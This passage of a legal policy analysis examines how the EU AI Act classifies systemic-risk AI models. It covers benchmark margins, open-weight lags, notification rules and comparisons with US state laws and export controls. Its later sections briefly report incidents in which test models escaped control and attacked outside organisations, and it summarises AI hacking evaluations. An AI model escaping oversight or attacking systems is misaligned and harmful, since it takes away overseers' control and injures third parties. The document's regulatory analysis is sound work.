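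The researchers would prefer a definition as open as the last reading, but they conclude that the law supports the reading based on the level of risk. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary writing. The Code of Practice also lists narrower capabilities, such as hacking. The researchers' conclusion seems right, but it has an awkward result.

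Suppose an attack would cause €1 billion of damage, and succeeds 8% of the time with help from a leading model but only 2% of the time with help from an average one. The higher risk is specific to leading models. Two years later, the success rate is 9% with leading models and 8% with average ones. The risk is no longer specific to leading models, so it can stop being systemic in law, even though it has not fallen and many more people can now take advantage of it.

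Hacker and colleagues also argue that a model belongs in the category only if it both has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. On this view, a model with near-perfect safeguards would stay outside the category however capable it was, and a model that still matched the best could leave if its risks were no longer specific to advanced models. They acknowledge that the wording of Article 51(1) at first suggests otherwise. The Commission's guidelines also conflict with this view, since under them a provider can't avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards.

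### Open-weight models

Both sides' arguments are easiest to test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models usually reach a level of capability some months after the closed models that first achieved it. Estimates of the delay vary with the skills that researchers test:

- Across many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, between January and May 2026. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put it at three months and about 7 points.
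- In hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- In hacking again, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The four-month figure may be somewhat low, since 8 points correspond to more than six months at the frontier's average pace. Estimates of the lag also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results placed its V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) tested the same model on a set of benchmarks that included unpublished ones and found a lag of about eight months, which put the model roughly at GPT-5's level. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have run open models through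 hosting services that make them perform worse.

The typical gap is 8 points, so a 5-point margin would exclude most open-weight models from the start. A 10-point margin would usually include them for less than two months before the frontier moved more than 10 points ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025, about 4 points behind the leader, so it would have qualified even under the 5-point margin. It would have lost its status 12 days later, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

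The developer of an open model can't recall copies people have already downloaded. AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing dangerous open models as "persistent and irreversible", because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. The most useful time to assess such a model is therefore before release. Some later duties would achieve little, and guarding the parameters against theft is pointless once the developer has published them.

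Tests of Kimi K3 partly support both sides. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Those who favour letting models leave the category could fairly argue that the greater danger was still at the frontier. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

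An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Preparation time had helped defenders find the flaws, but the model could still exploit the delay before users received the update. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier in hacking, so a strict relative definition would probably have left it out.

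### What the Act can do about overtaken models

The compute presumption partly answers the moving-target objection, because a model's training compute doesn't change when rivals improve. GPT-4 remains above the 10^25 line, even though Epoch AI scores its two 2023 versions at only about 122 and 126, more than 40 points behind Astra. (If a provider notified such an old model today, it would have a good argument for rebutting the presumption.)

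The presumption works much less well for open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 scores 148, more than 20 points above GPT-4, but Epoch estimates its training compute at only 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are a little over 4 × 10^24, so the presumption covers none of the three.

The Commission can designate models that the presumption does not cover, which gives them a more stable status. Because designation can rest on a model's impact, a popular model could stay in the category after better ones appear. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must wait at least six months after the decision to request a reassessment, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission then considers whether the model still presents systemic risks under the criteria in Annex XIII. A rival's better model does not by itself change how a model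 measures on some of these criteria, such as the number of users.

Designation requires officials to examine each model separately, and they may do so only after its release. For an open-weight model, that could be too late to prevent misuse. AISI published its test results for DeepSeek V4-Pro about three months after the model came out. That is not slow for careful work, but people could download the model throughout that time.

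When a model leaves the category, its provider must still meet the Article 53 duties for all general-purpose models, but these don't include assessing systemic risks or reporting serious incidents. The provider of an open-source model would also regain the exemption from the documentation duties.

### Status that is never lost

The simplest fix would be for every model to keep its status for as long as its provider offers it. Providers could then plan ahead, and a competitor's launch would not end their duties. This rule also fits the Commission's practice of classifying a model when it first meets the condition.

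The category would grow quickly under a generous margin. A count from Epoch AI's data shows that between 2 August 2025, when the duties began, and 2 August 2026, developers released 27 models within 5 points of the leader at the time, and 56 within 10 points. The number under the Act would be smaller, since versions from one pre-training run count as a single model. Even so, after a few years the AI Office would have to follow dozens of older models, unless providers withdrew them.

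Permanent status would also treat similarly capable models differently. GPT-5, with 150 points, would remain covered because it led in 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 152 points in June 2026 but would never enter the category under a 10-point rule, because the leader already had 162.5. A company could respond by withdrawing its older models early, which would inconvenience customers and leave the newer, uncovered model available.

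A better rule would let a provider apply for release from the category after a fixed period, as Article 52(5) already does for designated models. The provider would have to show that the model's risks had become acceptable, not just that better models exist.

### A relative test with an absolute threshold

Lawmakers could also cover any model that is either close to the most advanced one or above a fixed level of capability. The relative test would bring in models with new and poorly understood abilities. The fixed threshold would bring in later models that reach a level already known to be dangerous, even if the most advanced models are far more capable by then.

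The fixed level would have to be set on a test of a dangerous ability. A threshold of 150 on a general score would already cover ten developers, including some whose models may pose little risk. The network attack test used by AISI and CAISI is closer to what lawmakers would need. If the standard were one complete attack in ten attempts, Kimi K3 would meet it, as would the four closed models that did so earlier. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

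Ten attempts are too few for a legal test, though. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten. With 44 attempts, the chance of failing every attempt falls to about 1%. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs between about $1 and $85, depending on the model, so the extra attempts would still be affordable.

An absolute threshold would also cover more models over time. But officials could raise it if defences improved, and they would have to justify the change with evidence about the danger. Under a purely relative definition, models leave the category automatically as better ones appear, and nobody has to check whether they are still dangerous.

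The Commission could introduce part of this without changing the definition in Article 3(64). Article 52 lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, so it could add results on tests of dangerous abilities to the grounds for designation. To designate a model, it would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. For a model well behind the frontier, it would probably have to rely on impact.

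### Separating the risk from the list of models

Hacker and colleagues go further and propose defining systemic risk by how serious the harm is and how widely it can spread, whichever model causes it. The Act would then state separately which models the Article 55 duties apply to. The criteria could include minimum training compute, a minimum benchmark score, release date or provider size.

This would let lawmakers be more honest about why they leave a model out. They could exempt small companies to limit their costs, or concentrate on a few models because officials have limited time, without implying that all other models are free of systemic risk. Removing a model from the list would be a policy choice, and the law could still recognise the harm the model might cause.

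Some of the suggested criteria would work badly alone. A release-date cutoff would cover every weak model released after it, and a limit based on company size could exempt a small developer with a very capable open-weight model. The proposal also doesn't settle whether the benchmark score should be fixed or should rise as frontier models improve, so lawmakers would still have to decide when a model can leave the category.

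Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to separate the two definitions. They could then reduce a provider's duties in stages. For example, the provider of a model that newer ones had surpassed might no longer need to commission new outside evaluations, but would still have to report serious incidents for as long as it offered the model.

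## How can a provider know whether its model is covered, and who decides?

Under the Act as it stands, each provider first assesses its own model. The European Commission can overrule that assessment, and the EU courts can review the Commission's decision. The procedure is in Article 52, and starting it is fairly easy for a provider whose model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, because the provider only has to count its own operations. A provider below that threshold also needs to know how capable its rivals' models are.

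### Notifying the Commission

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At that point it knows it will cross the compute threshold, so under Article 52(1) it has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission, even if training starts in April.

In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to state their estimated compute in the notification, to two significant figures, and explain how they calculated it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold does not need to notify the Commission, but the Commission wants it to keep monitoring its compute during training and throughout the model's lifecycle.

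A provider can contest the classification, but doing so does not suspend its Article 55 duties, and Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision. According to the guidelines, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. If the training run in this example takes 92 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 FLOP on day 40, so the duties would begin before training is half finished.

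### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in two ways that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission strongly advises the provider to submit, in addition to actual or forecast benchmark results, details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider selected its data, which tools the model will use, and how much text the model can take in at once.

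This argument is difficult to make because a provider presents it "with its notification", which in the example is due before training starts. The company would have to predict that its model will be disappointing and still pay to train it. It is more likely to discover the weakness when it tests the finished model, but Article 52 has no procedure for that situation. Providers can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) only for models that the Commission has designated. The article does not stop the Commission from considering late evidence, and it would be sensible for the Commission to commit to doing so in its guidelines.

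Under the guidelines, if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify again. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also do so if the original information was incomplete or misleading.

The provider can instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Safeguards are not enough to support this argument, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could leave the category by adding safeguards and would then have no duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

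The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would succeed. A difficult case would be a company that removed virology papers from its training data, so its model learned little about viruses. The company could call this a characteristic of the model, while the Commission could call it a safeguard. The Commission's reasoning applies better to refusals added after training than to knowledge the model never had. The company would still have to address other systemic risks, such as hacking.

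Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects them, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. The duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them.

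### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model itself, including one below the compute threshold. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which are reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
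- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can access;
- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

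The annex does not specify how much weight each criterion has or how many a model must meet. The fourth criterion refers to thresholds for each type of input and output, but the Act contains none.

The annex sets a numerical threshold only for reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption does not automatically put the model in the category. For example, a cheap model inside popular accounting software could have 10,000 business users without being especially capable. To designate it, the Commission would still have to conclude that its overall impact was equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities.

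Business users are also hard to count. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and the annex does not specify whether to count a company that uses the model only through another firm's product. The Joint Research Centre has published a separate study on the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

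The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must include reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the provider. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

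Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the Article 51 conditions bears more directly on classification. The omission probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after any kind of alert.

When a provider's duties start depends on why the Commission designated its model. If the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider. If it designates the model because the provider failed to notify it, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine. Each time the Commission maintains a designation, the provider must wait another six months before requesting a reassessment.

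### Below the compute threshold

The provider in the earlier example, whose model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, has a harder time knowing whether its model is covered. If the model matches the most advanced models, it is in the category without any decision by the Commission, and the Article 55 duties apply immediately.

It is less clear whether this provider has to notify the Commission. The guidelines' footnote on notification exempts it. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* supports that reading, because it connects notification with the requirements that lead to the presumption. But Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 52 also lists "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as triggers.

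A provider that relied on the footnote would have a good defence against a fine for failing to notify. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes rules for using it. If the Commission then departs from those rules without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. But the footnote concerns only notification, so it would not excuse the provider from the Article 55 duties.

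To find out whether those duties apply, the provider has to compare its model with its rivals'. For a fee, it can run benchmarks on the public versions of those models, but usually not on versions with fewer safeguards. For hacking and biology, it may therefore have to rely on the scores its rivals publish.

Better access would solve only part of the problem, because the provider still would not know which margin applies. A model nine index points behind the leader is covered if the margin is 10 points but not if it is 5.

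Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. She points out that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal know-how. That fairly describes current practice, but the Commission has more power than she suggests, because Article 51(3) lets it specify benchmarks and indicators. She proposes a public taxonomy to make providers' choices about safety visible. The same idea would help with classification if providers had to disclose which rival models, benchmarks and margin they used.

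Until the Commission sets a margin, a cautious provider can keep a dated record of its comparison and ask the AI Office for its view. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. An informal answer would not bind a court, but it would make a later fine harder to justify.

### The objection from legal certainty

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a customs case, the Court of Justice held that rules imposing charges must be clear and precise, so that people can know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. A provider near the frontier can argue that the definition of high-impact capabilities fails this standard. The provider's duties depend on facts about other companies' models and on a margin that nobody has published, yet it can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover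 for a breach.

The main reply is that EU law does not require perfect precision. In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that some uncertainty is inherent in legal rules and asked whether a rule was so ambiguous that people could not resolve their doubts with sufficient certainty. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court also drew on *Cantoni v France* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need expert advice to understand it. This applies especially to professionals, who can be expected to take particular care in assessing the risks of their work.

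AI developers fit this description well. They employ specialists in testing models and often publish comparisons with rivals' models when they release a new one. OpenAI can be confident that GPT-6 Astra is among the most advanced models, and a company whose model scores 40 index points lower can be equally confident that its model is not.

The reply is much weaker for models between these extremes. Experts can help a company find an answer that already exists in the law or the technical evidence, but they cannot discover a margin that the authorities have not chosen. The Court would probably uphold the definition itself, since its meaning is clear for many models. It would find it harder to uphold a fine against a provider whose model was below the compute threshold and who had reasonably concluded, after a careful comparison, that the model fell short.

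### How much the Commission can decide

The Commission could specify the test in a delegated act, but the EU treaties limit what such an act can do. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets lawmakers delegate only non-essential elements of a law and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices are essential elements, so the legislature must adopt them.

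Choosing benchmarks and updating a compute figure look like technical work, and Article 51(3) expressly gives both tasks to the Commission. Setting the margin is closer to a political choice, because it determines how many companies the duties apply to. Using Epoch AI's scores for August 2026, a 5-point margin would have covered two developers, and a 10-point margin would have covered eight. A critic could argue that if the Act leaves a choice this significant to the Commission, Parliament and the Council have delegated an essential element of the law.

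Parliament and the Council probably made the essential choice themselves when they decided to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If so, the Commission would be working out what "match" means in practice. It could adopt either of these margins if it gave good reasons, but it could not cover models 40 points behind the leader, because they do not match the most advanced models in any ordinary sense. It also could not replace the comparison with a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, because Article 51(3) gives it no power to amend Article 3(64).

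The courts can also examine whether a test measures what the law requires. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled a delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners because the Commission had specified tests with an empty dust container, although the underlying directive required information about energy consumption during use. A delegated act that classified AI models by unsuitable benchmarks could face a similar challenge.

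### What the authorities had done by December 2026

The Commission had other priorities for most of 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. The Commission has said it will update them when necessary, so a provider should check for a newer version before relying on a particular paragraph.

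The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, so for the first ten months in which the duties applied, there was nobody to send a qualified alert. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's work includes model classification. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The members also include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the benchmark formula for the Joint Research Centre, and José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on ADeLe, so the panel has the expertise to advise on a test for high-impact capabilities.

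So far the scientific panel has spent much of its time on problems other than classifying models. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, and it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it discussed its initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list classification among these topics, although the work on evaluations could contribute to it.

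The AI Office's first information requests, sent in August, are the best evidence that it already has a working view of which providers are in the category. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. This fits Mätzler's date of 24 August better than Mondaq's of 29 August. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, so the Office must have decided which providers to send those questions to, perhaps using the providers' own notifications.

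Article 52(6) requires a public list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list does not appear to have been available by December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began. Even a list without scores would help providers near the frontier, because they could test the listed models and see roughly how capable a model must be for the Commission to treat it as covered.

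There is also no publicly known designation, successful rebuttal or court judgment on high-impact capabilities. Some decisions may be unpublished, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce whether it accepts or rejects a provider's arguments.

The first court case may concern another question, whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Legal experts disagree on this, and in the summer's incidents such models attacked outside organisations. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. This position is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which expect providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks continuously from the start of the large pre-training run.

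In November, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions and could open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". These cases are unlikely to clarify what counts as matching the most advanced models, because both companies are clearly among the leaders.

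Borderline cases would need more staff time, since officials would have to examine each model. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a model can also report problems to the Office through new tools. Their reports could alert it to a capable model whose provider has not notified it, but officials would still need a margin to decide whether that model belongs in the category.

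## How do other laws draw a line when the technology keeps moving?

The European Commission has to compare models with the most advanced ones, but it has not published how close a model must come to qualify. It also has to update a compute threshold and has no schedule for doing so. Lawmakers in three American states avoided the comparison by using fixed numbers, and AI companies have written thresholds that describe what a model can do. Rules on computer exports, air pollution and banking have been in use for much longer, so their faults are better known.

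| Regime | What regulators or companies measure | Who moves the line, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Training compute and company revenue | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| OpenAI's safety framework | What a model can do or help someone do | The company, when it chooses |
| US export controls on computers | Operations per second | The government, at irregular intervals |
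| US Clean Air Act, section 112 | Emissions of the cleanest plants | The environmental agency, with a review every eight years |
| Global bank rules | A bank's share of a sample's total | Supervisors, who recalculate every year |

### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly the EU's general-purpose AI model) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

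A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

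California's lawmakers wrote in their Act's findings that they wanted to "track the frontier" without burdening smaller companies behind it. They acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks in future, which might then require another law. The legislature explained why it left some developers out without implying that their models would always be safe, which is close to what Hacker and colleagues recommend for the EU.

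A developer can check both numbers without testing its model or knowing anything about its rivals. But the compute threshold has the same weaknesses as the EU's. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3% of 10^26 FLOP, so California's law would not cover it however well it performed. The revenue condition can't correct that, since it only reduces the number of companies with the fuller duties. A start-up with $200 million in revenue could train the best model in the world without having to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments.

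New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's two thresholds instead.

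Illinois adopted the same thresholds in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. (The web version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the superscript in the compute figure, printing 10^26 as "1026".) Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to commission independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

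The 10^26 figure is older than all three laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above that level, as Heim and Koessler describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law.

The three definitions differ slightly for companies that modify someone else's model. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes a very large open-weight model should therefore not be covered. Illinois shortened this wording and refers only to training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so the exclusion is less certain there.

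### Who reviews the states' numbers

California's Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Unlike Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the statute lists criteria that the department must consider: how early a developer could tell that it was covered, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favour compute and revenue over benchmark scores, which a developer can't know before training.

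The department can only recommend changes, and lawmakers would have to pass a bill to make them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments replaced that power with the yearly report and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The European Commission has more freedom because it can change its threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

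People may also disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler give more efficient training as a reason to lower a compute threshold. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, and the growing number of smaller developers that reach it. Society's defences and the number of capable attackers matter too. California's instruction to keep the definition "at the frontier" would mostly mean raising the threshold.

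From 2028, a New York office must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates", and an Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. Neither law singles out the definitions for review, though an earlier Illinois bill would have had a state department review them specifically. New York's office can also make rules to implement the law, but the clause granting this power does not mention the thresholds.

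Because the three legislatures are on separate schedules, a company could eventually be a large frontier developer in one state but not in another. California reduces this risk by telling its department to align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes.

New York and Illinois also make large developers file a disclosure statement, and New York must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered. Outsiders still can't look this up for the EU's systemic-risk category.

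### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further than a revenue condition. They want a company's duties to be triggered by its overall activity in AI, such as its yearly spending on research and development, instead of by its models. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the amount only as an illustration.

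Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that legislators will find compute increasingly hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a company uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design and then trains a successor below the threshold, the law would also have to settle the harder question of whether the successor is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect the answers to differ between states and to become outdated quickly.

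They also reject dangerous capabilities as a trigger, at least for now. Researchers disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Such a trigger would also discourage testing, because a developer that found a dangerous capability would take on new duties. The EU's compute presumption avoids this problem, but a provider below 10^25 FLOP still has some reason to avoid comparing its model closely with the most advanced ones.

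They argue more broadly that some risks do not belong to any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models might work together on a task that none could do alone. A company might have one model that acts very independently but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. The two together could be more dangerous than either model.

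Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. US regulators approve drugs individually because a drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory. Many of their bank rules instead depend on the bank's size, because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Banking is the better comparison for frontier AI because companies constantly update their products and safeguards.

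A spending threshold is easier to plan around than a relative definition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the group of leading models. The threshold would still need updating, because a company that spends $130 million and doubles its budget every year passes $1 billion after three years, even if it is no closer to the frontier. Companies would also have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects count as covered research, which would replace some of the difficulty of counting operations with accounting problems.

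The proposal is weakest when a developer builds a capable model on a small budget. It would leave out a developer that spent $300 million and released an open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities, even though that model could cause the same harm as a richer company's. A spending trigger is therefore better suited to duties about how a company is run than to a duty to test every dangerous model.

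Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design, in which a model's properties bring a company under the law but the duties cover more of the company's activities. SB 53 works much like this. A frontier model brings a company under the law, the revenue condition selects the larger companies, and their frameworks must cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased model parameters. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider to secure a model's infrastructure, but that duty applies to each systemic-risk model. The EU could not switch to a spending trigger without amending the Act.

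### Levels defined by what a model can do

AI companies often define their own thresholds by what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention |
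| Cybersecurity | Removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI committed to sufficient safeguards before it released a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also required them during development.

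These levels do not depend on how a model ranks against others. Every developer's model could reach High in the same month, or none might reach it for years. Some of the definitions still include a comparison, but to a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measured a model's help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against the company's situation in 2024. A law could also use a fixed baseline, so that its capability threshold would not move as models improve.

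Turning the descriptions into a legal test would be harder. Phrases such as "meaningful" help or "reasonably" defended targets require judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement about its own products. Regulators would need to tie each level to specific tests, such as the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI used, and state how often a model has to succeed. Those tests would become outdated too, but the level of danger that lawmakers had chosen would stay the same.

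Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In the same April 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's conduct can therefore affect the safeguards but not the level. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for federal AI rules, argues that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

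State law now makes such changes more visible. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework and up to $3 million for later ones. But both states let developers choose the thresholds, so a company could set them very high and still comply. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

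A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members, could take that choice away from individual companies. A proposal in Lawfare would put all frontier AI developers under such a body, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The body could update technical thresholds faster than a legislature. But the companies it regulated would have a strong interest in where it set them, so the proposal concentrates on how to govern the organisation.

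### Export controls: a speed limit that kept rising

The US government has long controlled exports of powerful computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s it measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials could calculate from a machine's design without running any software. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above the limits shown in the table to about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India.

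| Date of announcement | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government kept the civilian limit unchanged for almost four years, then raised it 27-fold in two and a half because ordinary computers had caught up with it. Apple used the controls to promote its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under them, in a 1999 television advertisement that showed the machine surrounded by tanks.

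Congress slowed updates with a 1997 law. It required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and it let the president raise that level only after giving Congress 180 days to consider the change. The increase announced in July 1999 therefore did not take effect until January 2000, and the president announced the next one on 1 February. Congress later cut the period to 60 days. The EU's three-month objection period for delegated acts falls between those two periods.

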